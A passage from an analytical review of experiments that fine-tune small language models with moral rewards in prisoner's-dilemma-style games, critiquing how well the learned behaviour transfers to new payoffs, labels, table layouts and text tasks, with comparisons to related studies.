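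Tennant and colleagues instead write that the selfish agent's policy forms "a classic Nash Equilibrium versus a TFT [tit-for-tat] opponent". In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection meets this condition in a single round. But in the repeated game, constant defection is not the best reply to tit-for-tat if the discount factor is above 1/3. Tit-for-tat isn't the best reply to constant defection either, since its opening cooperation earns 0 when defecting would have earned 1. The description makes more sense if the training effectively turned the repeated game into a series of separate rounds.

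The broader claim in the slides, that mutual defection is the most likely equilibrium for learning agents in social dilemmas, is easier to defend. The selfish agent of 2023, for example, learned to defect against tit-for-tat even though its training gave later rounds plenty of weight. So although one-round scoring is enough to explain why Gemma defected, Gemma might still have defected under different scoring. Retraining the selfish Gemma agent with points from the rest of the episode included in each score would test this directly.

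The experimenters chose tit-for-tat partly because they thought it might be a good "teacher" of retaliation, reciprocity and cooperation, but under one-round scoring, retaliation never lowers the reward for the defection that provoked it. Tit-for-tat affects which histories appear in the prompts and how many points are available, but the agent's best move would be the same against any other opponent. The combined agent's reciprocity must therefore come from the deontological penalty, since the game reward alone produced constant defection against the same opponent.

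The large contrast between selfish and moral agents may also depend on this scoring. A selfish agent that learned to consider later rounds could have cooperated with tit-for-tat for its own benefit. The utilitarian reward would then have changed behavior against this opponent much less, and the experimenters would have needed another opponent, such as an agent that always cooperates, to tell a moral agent from a patient selfish one.

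### Short answers and missing comparisons

These results come from one small model, and other models may respond differently to similar rewards. For example, a brief model card from moralgym reports that a similar combined reward produced strict reciprocity in the same Gemma model but almost unconditional cooperation in Mistral-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

The agents also had very little room to reason. Tennant and colleagues limited replies during training to two tokens, the length of each action label. Both labels begin with the word "action", so the agent probably made its whole moral decision when it chose the final digit. A model that could write out its reasoning might notice that its opponent can retaliate, although one-round scoring would still reward it for defecting. The prompt also included only one round of history. A single pair of moves isn't enough to distinguish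 tit-for-tat from an opponent that plays at random, so the agent could adapt to its opponent's strategy only through training.

The experimenters left about one in six of the early runs out of the averages because the model never produced a legal answer. It is fairly clear why training failed in these runs. If every sampled answer is illegal, every score is −6 and there is no better answer to reinforce. Excluding these runs doesn't undermine the finding that successful runs followed their rewards, but it makes the method look more reliable than it was.

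Putting the moral rule in the prompt is simpler than fine-tuning, and Tennant and colleagues tried this with the model before fine-tuning it. One prompt told the model to treat kindly those who had treated it kindly, and another told it to maximize the sum of all players' payoffs. Both prompts then presented the usual game and asked for the highest possible score, which partly conflicted with the moral rule. The model rarely gave a legal answer to either prompt, and Tennant and colleagues could not observe any effect of the moral instructions.

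It is unclear whether fine-tuning produces more cooperation than a well-written instruction would. The experimenters could have compared the probabilities that the untrained model assigned to the two action labels, even if it seldom wrote either. This would also have shown whether Gemma favored "action1" before training. Such a preference might explain some of the deontological agent's extra cooperation.

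## Transfer to games with other payoffs

Transfer occurs when trained behavior appears in situations that were not part of training. A new payoff table is useful for testing transfer because different payoffs can change which move is right under a moral rule. When Tennant and colleagues tested their agents on four unfamiliar games, the agents trained on the utilitarian reward kept cooperating even where this lowered the total payoff.

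An agent trained on that reward could have learned to value the total payoff, and so pick whichever move it expects to raise it, or it could have learned a habit of cooperating whatever the payoffs are. The prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish the two, because cooperating always raises the total there. A test needs a game in which cooperating can lower the total.

The model also had little need to acquire the value during training, because every prompt contained the same payoff table. Only the report of the previous round and the order of the two labels in the text varied, so a model could learn the best policy while ignoring the table.

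### The five test games

Tennant and colleagues tested the agents on the prisoner's dilemma and four other games. The agent's points come first in each cell.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the opponent defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Stag hunt** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Chicken** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
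| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Defective coordination** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Neither concert is the more cooperative choice, so the label "cooperate" is arbitrary. In defective coordination, the labels are misleading because both players want to make the same move and earn four times as much when both "defect" as when both "cooperate".

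The move that maximizes the expected utilitarian reward can depend on what the opponent is likely to do. In defective coordination, the players earn a total of 2 points if both cooperate, 8 if both defect, and nothing if their moves differ. If the opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the expected total is 2*q* when the agent cooperates and 8(1 − *q*) when it defects, so defecting is better whenever *q* is below 4/5. The same comparison identifies the better move in each of the other games.

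| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect | Move with the highest expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 6 | 4 | 2 | Cooperate |
| **Stag hunt** | 8 | 3 | 2 | Cooperate |
| **Chicken** | 4 | 5 | 0 | Cooperate, unless *q* is above 5/6 |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 5 | 0 | 5 | Make the move the opponent is more likely to make |
| **Defective coordination** | 2 | 0 | 8 | Defect, unless *q* is above 4/5 |

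The stag hunt is no better than the prisoner's dilemma at distinguishing an agent that cares about the total payoff from one that cooperates out of habit, since cooperating always raises the total there too. Chicken can distinguish them only if the agent is fairly sure that its opponent will cooperate. Defective coordination is the clearest test of the five, because an agent that cares about the total should defect unless it has strong evidence that its opponent will cooperate.

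### Moral regret

To compare agents across games, Tennant and colleagues used moral regret, the highest moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the agent obtained. They calculated it separately for the deontological and utilitarian rewards and applied both measures to every agent, including those trained on other rewards.

For the deontological reward, the highest attainable value is 0, so the regret is 3 points each time the agent defects against an opponent who has just cooperated. For the utilitarian reward, the regret depends on the payoff table. In defective coordination, the highest total payoff is 8. If the agent cooperates and the opponent defects, the total is 0 and the regret is 8. If both cooperate, the total is 2 and the regret is 6. An agent that always cooperates with an opponent who cooperates half the time therefore has an average regret of 7 points a round,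 or 87.5% of the maximum. Tennant and colleagues normalized their results this way because the highest total ranges from 5 to 8 across the games.

### Results against a random opponent

In the tests, each model played ten episodes of five rounds in every game, under new action labels. Its opponent moved at random, so the model had to respond to a variety of histories. Each reward had five separately trained models, so the results for one reward in one game come from 250 moves.

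The deontological agents almost never broke their norm in any of the five games. They mostly defected after the opponent had defected, so they were responding to the report of the previous round rather than repeating one favored label.

The utilitarian agents cooperated nearly every time, regardless of the opponent's last move or the payoffs. They had less utilitarian regret than the other agents on most of the games, but they did worse on the coordination games, and worst in defective coordination. They also matched the deontological agents on deontological regret, since an agent that always cooperates cannot defect against a cooperator.

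Agents trained on the game reward or the combined reward had higher regret on both measures. Like the moral agents, each made similar choices in all five games. This suggests that the selfish agents were also acting out of habit. Against an opponent that moves at random, a player earns more by defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky it earns an average of 1.5 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting. An agent that had learned to pursue its own points should have changed its behavior between the two games. Models trained against another language model instead of tit-for-tat behaved much the same, with a little more noise.

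In their conference slides, Tennant and colleagues conclude that norm-based policies "generalise better to other games" than consequentialist ones. The regret scores support this, but the deontological agents had an easier test because their reward depends only on the moves. The same policy is therefore optimal for them in every game, and an agent that ignored the payoffs could have zero regret throughout. The utilitarian agents had to adjust to a change in the best move.

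Low deontological regret may not be desirable in defective coordination. If the opponent has just cooperated, the norm requires the agent to cooperate, although both players would be better off if they switched to defecting. People usually object to defecting against a cooperator because it is a betrayal. That reason for the norm doesn't apply here, because defecting is an attempt to reach the best outcome for both players.

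### What constant cooperation would score

The payoff tables can be used to predict how an agent would do if it had learned only to cooperate. The percentages below are calculated from those tables, not measured in the experiment. They show the expected total as a share of the highest total in the game, assuming the random opponent cooperates half the time.

| Game | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects | Best expected result |
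|---|---|---|---|
| **Chicken** | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| **Stag hunt** | 69% | 31% | 69% |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Defective coordination** | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |

The first column fits what Tennant and colleagues observed. The utilitarian agents did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the three coordination games, especially defective coordination.

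This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly any agent would produce a similar order. A random opponent's next move does not depend on the history, so the expected total depends only on how often the agent cooperates overall. If it cooperates in a fraction *p* of rounds, its expected share of the maximum is 50 + 40*p* percent in chicken, 50 + 33*p* in the prisoner's dilemma, 31 + 38*p* in the stag hunt, 50 in Bach or Stravinsky and 50 − 38*p* in defective coordination. Whenever *p* is above zero, chicken ranks first, the prisoner's dilemma second and the coordination games below them. This is why Tennant and colleagues found the same broad pattern for all their fine-tuned agents, regardless of the reward.

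Much of the regret was unavoidable, as the last column shows. No agent can coordinate with an opponent that moves at random, so even a perfect utilitarian would lose 10% of the maximum in chicken, 17% in the prisoner's dilemma, 31% in the stag hunt and 50% in each of the other two games. In Bach or Stravinsky the expected loss is 50% whatever the agent does, so the score doesn't measure what the agent learned, and the larger regret there is not evidence that the utilitarian policy transferred badly.

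An agent that always cooperates gets the best expected result in four of the five games. The exception is defective coordination, where the pair earns an average of 1 point a round if the agent always cooperates and 4 if it always defects. In that game, a thoroughly selfish agent could do better by the utilitarian standard than a thoroughly cooperative one.

The scores against a random opponent can therefore distinguish the value from the habit in one of the five games. The agents' moves are better evidence, because the utilitarian agents kept cooperating in that game.

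The prompts may also be flawed. In the examples that Tennant and colleagues published for all five games, the agent defected and the opponent, A, cooperated in the previous round, "so you got 4 points and A got 0 points". Those are the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and they contradict the table in each of the other four prompts. In defective coordination, for instance, both players would have received nothing. This may be only a copying error in the published examples. If the test prompts contained it too, the models received conflicting information about the payoffs, and a model that used the payoffs might have behaved less sensibly.

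### Two explanations for the utilitarian failure

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations for the utilitarian agents' behavior. One is that mutual cooperation was optimal in the only game the agents trained on, so they acquired a bias toward cooperation unrelated to the goal behind the reward. The training prompts always used the same payoff table, which makes this explanation plausible.

The other explanation is that the agents could not take account of the opponent's previous move. This may be true, since they cooperated after every kind of history, but it does not explain the failure in defective coordination, because a random opponent's previous move does not predict its next one. An agent that knew nothing about the history and thought either move equally likely could still work out from the payoff table that it should expect a total of 4 from defecting and 1 from cooperating.

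The evidence suggests that agents trained with the utilitarian reward learned a habit rather than learning to compare total payoffs. Tennant and colleagues found no sign that these agents compared the totals, though a larger model might. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model that had to answer without reasoning, and largely from one game.

The distinction is harder to draw for the deontological reward, because an agent with a reliable habit of not defecting after cooperation fully satisfies the reward. This conditional habit survived a change of payoffs, but the agents' obedience to the norm in the defective coordination game suggests that they had not learned anything about betrayal or fairness. A better test would need a game in which experimenters swapped the harmful and helpful actions and trained the agents to identify the harmful one from its effects.

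*MoralReason* (2025), a later project on training moral reasoning in language models, objects more generally that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it difficult to prove that the agents generalized at all. The test prompts did share the training prompt's format and differed mainly in their labels and numbers. The objection applies more strongly to the deontological result, where the agents passed. The utilitarian agents failed in defective coordination even with a familiar format, and a less familiar one is unlikely to have made the task easier.

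### A cleaner test

A different game could show whether the agent is acting on a value or out of habit, without requiring it to predict its opponent. Suppose that defecting gained a player 3 points instead of 1, and that cooperating gave the opponent 1 point instead of 3. Each player would then get 1 point if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player would get 0 and the defector 4. Game theorists call a game with this order of payoffs deadlock.

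Swapping only the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection means that cooperating now lowers the total payoff by 2 points, whatever the opponent does. An agent with a utilitarian value should therefore always defect, while one with a cooperative habit would always cooperate, so the two would behave differently against any opponent, including a random one.

Experimenters could also change the payoffs gradually. If cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives the opponent *b* points, the utilitarian reward favors cooperation when *b* is above 1 and defection when it is below. A model that had learned the utilitarian value would switch near *b* = 1. A model that cooperated at both *b* = 3 and *b* = 0.5 would have learned something else. If a model did switch, experimenters could use the switching point to estimate how much weight it put on the opponent's points. Tennant and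 colleagues tested neither deadlock nor gradual changes in payoffs.

### Habits in other models

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) varied payoffs in this way with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model that had not been trained on moral rewards. GPT-4o played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player sees the other's move before choosing, with six sets of payoffs and 50 sessions for each. It cooperated as the first player in 94 to 100% of sessions. Among human participants in an earlier experiment, the rate ranged from 18 to 43% and was generally higher when cooperation paid better.

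One of the six payoff sets works like defective coordination. Mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points (90 in total), while defecting against a cooperator earned one player 90 and the other 10 (100 in total). A second player who wanted to maximize the total would therefore defect against a cooperator. GPT-4o cooperated 90% of the time.

Lu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have been applying a fixed rule, "cooperate when possible", although it almost never cooperated after the first player had defected. A preference for equal payoffs would also explain the 90% figure. In the statistical model that Lu and colleagues fitted to the choices, a dislike of earning more than the other player had much more weight for GPT-4o than for people. Under either explanation, GPT-4o was not maximizing the total payoff. A model can therefore have a cooperative habit before any moral fine-tuning,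 so experimenters should test how the original model responds to payoffs before attributing a habit to the reward.

In *Strategy, Not Payoffs*, Caiata, Pulyassary and colleagues (2026) directly tested how training in one game affects play in another. They fine-tuned 49 language models of at most three billion parameters on 15 games. They trained each model on one game at a time, using 20,000 examples of equilibrium play, and then tested it on the other 14. The training used example answers and selfish equilibria, without moral rewards or reinforcement learning. The payoffs varied between examples and the labels were random letters, so the models could not succeed by memorizing either.

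The combination of training game and test game accounted for 77% of the variation in transfer, and the choice of language model for only 3%. Two features of a game's equilibrium helped predict the results for games left out of the analysis: how much players should randomize, and how much the best move changes with the opponent's. The raw payoffs predicted these results no better than knowing which games were involved.

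Models trained on the prisoner's dilemma did well in deadlock and in a third game where a selfish player always does best by defecting. But there was no meaningful transfer in either direction between any of these games and harmony, a game where a selfish player always does best by cooperating. The models seem to have learned to defect rather than to maximize their own points, which would have led them to cooperate in harmony.

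Because the labels were random, this habit must have depended on some feature of the payoff table. One candidate is a rule to choose the action that gives the player more than the opponent whenever their moves differ. That rule gives the right answer in the prisoner's dilemma and deadlock but the wrong one in harmony. Caiata and colleagues did not test it, but it shows that a model can use the payoffs and still not learn the goal its trainers intended.

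Their results also suggest why the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor game for teaching a utilitarian value. An agent rewarded for the total payoff should always cooperate there, just as a selfish player should in harmony. Harmony was one of the least effective training games for improving play in other games, while chicken was one of the most effective. Under a utilitarian reward, the best move in chicken depends on the opponent's move, so an agent that could predict its opponent's moves would not maximize its reward by always cooperating.

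Many of the 15 games had targets that required players to randomize, so a model trained on chicken could have improved on them by becoming less certain about every choice, without learning any strategy. Learning to play a selfish equilibrium also differs from learning to maximize the total payoff. Training utilitarian agents on chicken and testing them on deadlock would answer the question more directly.

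Another possibility is to show the model how to calculate a value. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sequential prisoner's dilemmas, using answers that worked through a stated utility function before giving the choice. One version used only the agent's own payoff. The other gave equal weight to that payoff and to the payoff the agent would get if its opponent followed the same strategy. The resulting models also behaved more consistently with their assigned preferences in trust and bargaining games. It is unclear how much of this came from the worked calculations and how much from using a larger model. However, the training answers connected the choice to the payoffs, unlike two-token replies to a single payoff table.

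In their slides, Tennant and colleagues propose training on more diverse prompts and games. The experiment by Caiata and colleagues suggests that varying the numbers within one type of game is not enough, because the same habit can be correct in every version. The training set would need games in which the moral rule recommends different moves. The choice of game also affects transfer beyond payoff tables. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on repeated public goods games, in which several players contribute to a shared pool, reduced harmful actions in unrelated text environments, while training on two-player reciprocity games did not.

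## Transfer to new wording, labels and layouts

The tests with new payoffs kept the wording of the prompt. Other tests change the framing, which is the way a choice is described, but keep the available moves, the payoffs and the player's information the same. An agent that has learned a moral rule about moves and payoffs should act the same way under every framing. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines a language model as strategically robust if the probabilities of its actions stay the same when the prompt changes but the payoffs do not.

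Tennant and colleagues ran several tests with new wording, labels and layouts, and reported most of them in their appendix. Their agents behaved much as before with new labels and with payoffs written out in sentences. Without payoffs, the agents' choices moved toward chance, and when the researchers swapped the meanings of the old labels, the agents' behavior reversed.

### New labels and swapped labels

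In the main tests, "action3" and "action4" replaced the training labels "action1" and "action2". The agents followed the same pattern with either pair, so they had not just memorized two strings. But the cooperative action still had the lower number and was still in the first row and first column of the payoff table. An agent could pass this test by choosing the lower number or the top row, without using the payoffs.

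Tennant and colleagues then returned to the original labels but reversed their meanings, so that "action2" now meant cooperating. They also listed "action2" first in the table, so the payoffs stayed in their usual cells and only the labels changed. An agent that used the payoffs would have switched words, but these agents kept choosing the words they had learned. The selfish agents kept answering "action2" and so appeared very moral, while the agents trained on moral rewards did worse.

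The deontological agents got worse when the labels were swapped, so their policy seems to have depended at least partly on the particular words. This also counts against the simple explanation that they always repeated their opponent's last word. An agent that did so would never defect against a cooperator, whatever the words meant, so swapping the labels would not have affected it.

The selfish agent still learned to defect when the experimenters reversed the labels before training, so the reward determines which word an agent learns to choose. But the agent may keep choosing that word when its meaning changes later. The experimenters tried the reversed labels in training only with the game reward. Repeating this with the deontological reward would show whether that agent's extra cooperation came from a preference for "action1".

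### The order of the payoff table

In another test, Tennant and colleagues kept the new labels but changed the order of the table's rows and columns. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When they reversed both, the selfish agents looked more cooperative than the deontological and utilitarian ones, choosing the cooperative label about as often as they had previously chosen the other label.

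The experimenters point out that the selfish agents' preferred action had been at the bottom left of the table, where the cooperative label now appeared. This can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the rows alone also moves the cooperative label to the bottom.

In training, the selfish agent's best answer was always "action2", which was also the higher number, the second row, the second column and the move with the higher payoff. The table below shows what the agent would do in each test if it followed only one of these cues.

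| Test prompt | Trained word | Higher number | Second row | Second column | Own payoff | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New labels** | – | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect | Mostly defected |
| **Old labels swapped** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect | Mostly cooperated |
| **New labels, columns reversed** | – | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Mostly defected |
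| **New labels, rows reversed** | – | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Mostly defected |
| **New labels, both reversed** | – | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Mostly cooperated |

An agent pursuing its own points in each round would defect in all five tests, but the selfish agents cooperated in two of them, so the payoffs alone cannot explain the results. No other single cue fits all five results. One rule that does is to choose the trained word if it is available, and otherwise to follow the majority of the number, row and column cues. Other rules would fit equally well.

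The table's order and the labels' meanings never changed in training, so an agent could earn the same reward by picking a familiar word or position as by comparing payoffs.

### Sentences, flatmates and the named game

Another version of the prompt replaced the payoff table with four sentences, each giving the points for one pair of moves. The agents made very similar choices, so their policies did not depend entirely on the table. However, the cooperative action still had the lower number, and the sentence about mutual cooperation came first.

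The opponent also changed from "another agent" to "a friend". This could matter because *Same Game, Different Story* estimates that describing a game as sharing with a friend raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with a business setting. That estimate covers three models and four games, and comes from reconstructing published results, not new tests. Tennant and colleagues' agents made similar choices, with no sign of so large an effect.

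Another prompt described two flatmates who each decide whether to clean or wait for the other to do it, and gave no points. The agents' choices were closer to random, although the selfish agents still leaned toward waiting and the deontological and utilitarian agents toward cleaning. The original Gemma model gave legal answers to this prompt more readily than to the payoff table. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the story resembles textbook explanations of the prisoner's dilemma in Gemma's training data.

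The flatmates may not be playing the prisoner's dilemma, because the prompt doesn't specify whether cleaning alone is worse than living in a dirty flat. If the dirty flat is worse, the game is chicken, and even a selfish flatmate should clean if the other is going to wait. The prompt also omits the usual request for the highest possible score. An agent could therefore have good reason to behave differently here.

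The experimenters also named the game, telling the model to assume the traditional payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Choices were again closer to random, with the same leanings. But the published prompt didn't specify which label meant cooperating, so neither answer was more moral than the other. The apparent leaning toward cooperation is therefore only a leaning toward "action3", which supports the explanation based on label order.

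### Prompts with no payoffs

Tennant and colleagues used three more prompts that described no outcomes. One contained only an instruction to choose "action3" or "action4". Another added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the last also included that agent's previous move.

With the simplest prompt, the deontological and utilitarian agents usually produced unrelated text, while those trained on the combined reward tended to choose a label. When the prompt mentioned a game, most agents chose a label more than 80% of the time. The deontological agents were very likely to choose "action3".

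The experimenters consider whether the trained values had spread to anything described as a game. They acknowledge that the agents may instead have matched the order of the new labels to the old ones, or just learned to choose the lower number. The explanations based on order are more convincing, because neither label in these prompts helped or harmed anyone, so an agent with good values would have had no reason to prefer one.

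When the prompt included the opponent's last move, the deontological and utilitarian agents matched cooperation, and the selfish and combined agents matched defection, more often than chance. These results are consistent with reciprocity but don't establish it, because an agent that always chooses "action3" will also match every opponent that has just chosen "action3". To demonstrate reciprocity, the experimenters would have to show that an agent's choice changes with its opponent's move.

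### A control for labels and positions

Researchers can remove these shortcuts by randomizing the prompt during training. For each prompt, a program would independently randomize which label means cooperating, the order of the rows and the order of the columns. An agent that always picked the same word or row would then cooperate half the time. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating is worth 2 points more than defecting, so this agent would earn an average of 1 point less than one that always cooperated. This difference in reward could train the agent to attend to the payoffs.

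The same method works for testing. Experimenters can combine both meanings of the labels with both orders of the table, keeping rows and columns in the same order, to get four prompts for one game. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that maximizes the total payoff cooperates in all four, while an agent that always chooses the same word or position cooperates in two. With only one version of the prompt, all of these agents could appear perfectly cooperative.

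Larger models need this control too. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters on games whose actions were called A and B. The models consistently preferred particular letters, which partly explained their poor choices. Some recent experiments still omit the control. The main behavioral experiment in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always used the labels A and B and listed the actions and payoffs in the same order. The paper reports that the experimenters did not rerun the relevant games with swapped labels or a different order.

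Randomizing the labels doesn't remove every shortcut. Caiata and colleagues' models, for example, still seem to have learned a habit of defecting. Experimenters can use random labels to show that an agent uses the payoffs, but they also have to change the payoffs to find out what it uses them for.

### Does a written reward make values transparent?

Tennant and colleagues present explicit rewards as a response to goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. They call these rewards "transparent, explicit moral alignment goals".

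The label tests are a serious objection to this argument. Anyone can read the reward function, but it only describes what the developers rewarded. After the labels were swapped, someone who read the game reward would expect the selfish agent to defect, because defecting still earned more points in each round. The agent cooperated instead, because it kept choosing the word that had previously meant defection. The experiment is a small, clear example of goal misgeneralization despite an explicit reward.

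Written rewards do make this kind of failure easier to detect. The formula gives the correct score for every move under any labels, so a program can check thousands of reworded prompts without new human ratings. It also specifies what should affect the score, so experimenters can safely randomize everything else. Although this is an advantage over learned rewards, it doesn't make the agent's values transparent. Developers can state exactly what they wanted and check whether the agent does it in the situations they test, but they still can't be sure what it will do elsewhere.

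Researchers might learn more by examining a model's internal activity. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama-3-8B, which had no moral fine-tuning. They found a direction in the model's activity that affected its choices in the prisoner's dilemma. By changing its strength at one layer, they could move the probability of cooperation from 0 to 92.5%. However, when they repeated the search with new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction that gave them little control by the same method. This kind of analysis could help show whether a morally trained agent responds to payoffs or to labels, but it is not yet a reliable way to read a model's values.

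### Framing effects without moral training

Wording can also determine whether models that haven't been fine-tuned on games cooperate. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked for an action without any reasoning. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, all three cooperated in every round. When the actions were called Circle and Square, average cooperation fell to between 36 and 52%. The same models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds in six randomly generated social dilemmas where Circle and Square were randomly assigned to the actions.

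Tennant and colleagues avoided the words "cooperate" and "defect" in their training prompts and didn't test how their agents responded to those words afterwards, so it is unknown how moral fine-tuning affects the way models already respond to them.

Moral descriptions have an effect too. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of simulated dilemmas that uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions, one about reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, one about protecting users' privacy, and one about making a product without harming the environment. The experimenters also varied whether the opponent always cooperated or always defected, and whether low earnings could end the game early. They ran each of the 32 combinations with five random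 seeds.

The models received no explicit goal. A model's cooperation score was the share of rounds in which it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, or the average share of its money that it contributed in the public goods game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| **GPT-4o** | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 19.9% | 48.7% |
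| **o3-mini** | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, but the increase ranged from 8 points for Qwen3 to 48 for GPT-4o. All the models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less when low earnings could end the game. For most models, cooperation was highest in the version about honest reporting and lowest in the one about privacy. Backmann and colleagues find this order notable because lying about earnings harms only the other player, while violating privacy harms people outside the game. They suggest it may arise because the players are partners in the honest-reporting version and competitors in the other two.

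These moral versions change more than the wording. Breaking a contract or harming a bystander is morally relevant even when the player's own payoffs stay the same, so a model should take it into account. Backmann and colleagues tested the effect of wording more directly by paraphrasing prompts in three ways for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 points, though the test covered just two of the 32 combinations. A morally trained agent should ideally respond strongly to moral facts and only slightly to paraphrasing.

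Other models are much less stable when the wording changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. One version described the choice as cooperating "fairly" or exploiting the other person "for personal gain". This raised cooperation by 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 compared with the standard wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no statistically significant change.

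Layout had a far larger effect in some of these models. Ye and colleagues instructed the players to maximize their long-term payoff and look for ways to exploit their opponent. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated in 98.2% of rounds if the instruction was a short paragraph, but in only 23.0% if nearly the same words formed a bulleted list. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation fell by a similar amount, while DeepSeek V3.2's fell by about 1 point. The program counted unreadable answers as defections after one retry, which could account for some of the difference. Against opponents with fixed strategies, GPT-5.2's cooperation fell by an average of 27 points, so the two copies probably amplified the change by reacting to each other.

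Payoff tables may themselves encourage selfish play. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,535 high-stakes stories with the structure of simple games, such as rival states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. When numerical payoffs were added to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the share of choices that maximized total welfare fell by an average of 10.6 points across 14 models, although Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o barely changed. Given only the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, models made the selfish equilibrium choice about 91% of the time.

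Order also affected these newer models. In games where both players had to choose the same option, randomizing the order of the options lowered success by an average of 10.5 points, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Stronger models may therefore rely less on position than the two-billion-parameter Gemma agents did. But Cobben and colleagues did not fine-tune any models on moral rewards, and training with fixed labels and a fixed table could teach a stronger model the same shortcuts.

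## From games to moral decisions in text

Outside matrix games, an agent chooses between actions described in ordinary language, and no fixed label stands for cooperation. Moral training on the games can therefore affect these decisions only if the model has learned something broader than a habit of answering "action1". *Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that a language model fine-tuned with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games then took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in interactive environments on unrelated subjects.

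Training reduced harmful actions only when the model played iterated public goods games, rather than two-player games of reciprocity, and the games' complexity matched its ability.

The 35% figure is the largest reduction, not the average. It is hard to interpret because the abstract does not give the models, reward formulas, test environments or starting rate. A 35% reduction could mean a drop from 20 harmful actions in every 100 to 13, or from 2 to 1.3. It would also help to know whether the model still completed its tasks, because an agent that does less will usually do less harm.

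### Public goods games

In a public goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into the pool. The pool grows, and all the players get an equal share of it, whether or not they contributed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes four-player versions in which every token contributed pays 0.5 or 0.8 tokens to each player. If the return is 0.5 and everyone starts with 10 tokens, the players end up with these amounts:

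| | Each contributor | Each non-contributor |
|---|---|---|
| **All four contribute everything** | 20 | – |
| **Three contribute everything** | 15 | 25 |
| **Nobody contributes** | – | 10 |

A player who contributes a token loses 0.5 tokens after the return and gives the other three players 1.5 in total. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, and a player who maximizes the total contributes everything. If the reward weights the other players' tokens by *w*, contributing is better when *w* is above 1/3, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used. With a return of 0.8, the threshold falls to 1/12.

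People usually contribute a lot at first in these games and less as the game is repeated, according to earlier research reviewed in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Experimenters have tried to sustain contributions by letting players pay to punish or reward each other.

### Why group games might teach more

The abstract of *Pedagogical Games* doesn't explain why the group games worked better, so any explanation is conjecture. One possibility is that two-player games teach reciprocity, which is less useful elsewhere. An agent with a single partner can do well by playing tit-for-tat, which means copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat has no exact equivalent in a group, because withholding a contribution punishes the cooperators along with the free riders. An agent that still learns to contribute may have learned to help others whether or not they have helped it.

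Research on people gives this idea some indirect support. Van Lange and Bergmann argue in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups* that people often find it easier to cooperate in pairs than in groups, partly because of reciprocity. But this doesn't show whether a language model will carry cooperation over to a different kind of task.

Another possible explanation is that a group game is closer to the situation in a story, where harmful actions often affect several people, including bystanders who cannot retaliate. Or the advantage may have nothing to do with morality. Public goods games can offer a range of contributions instead of two labels, and the payoffs depend on more players, so the training prompts may have been more varied. However, a model can learn to always contribute everything as easily as it can learn to always cooperate.

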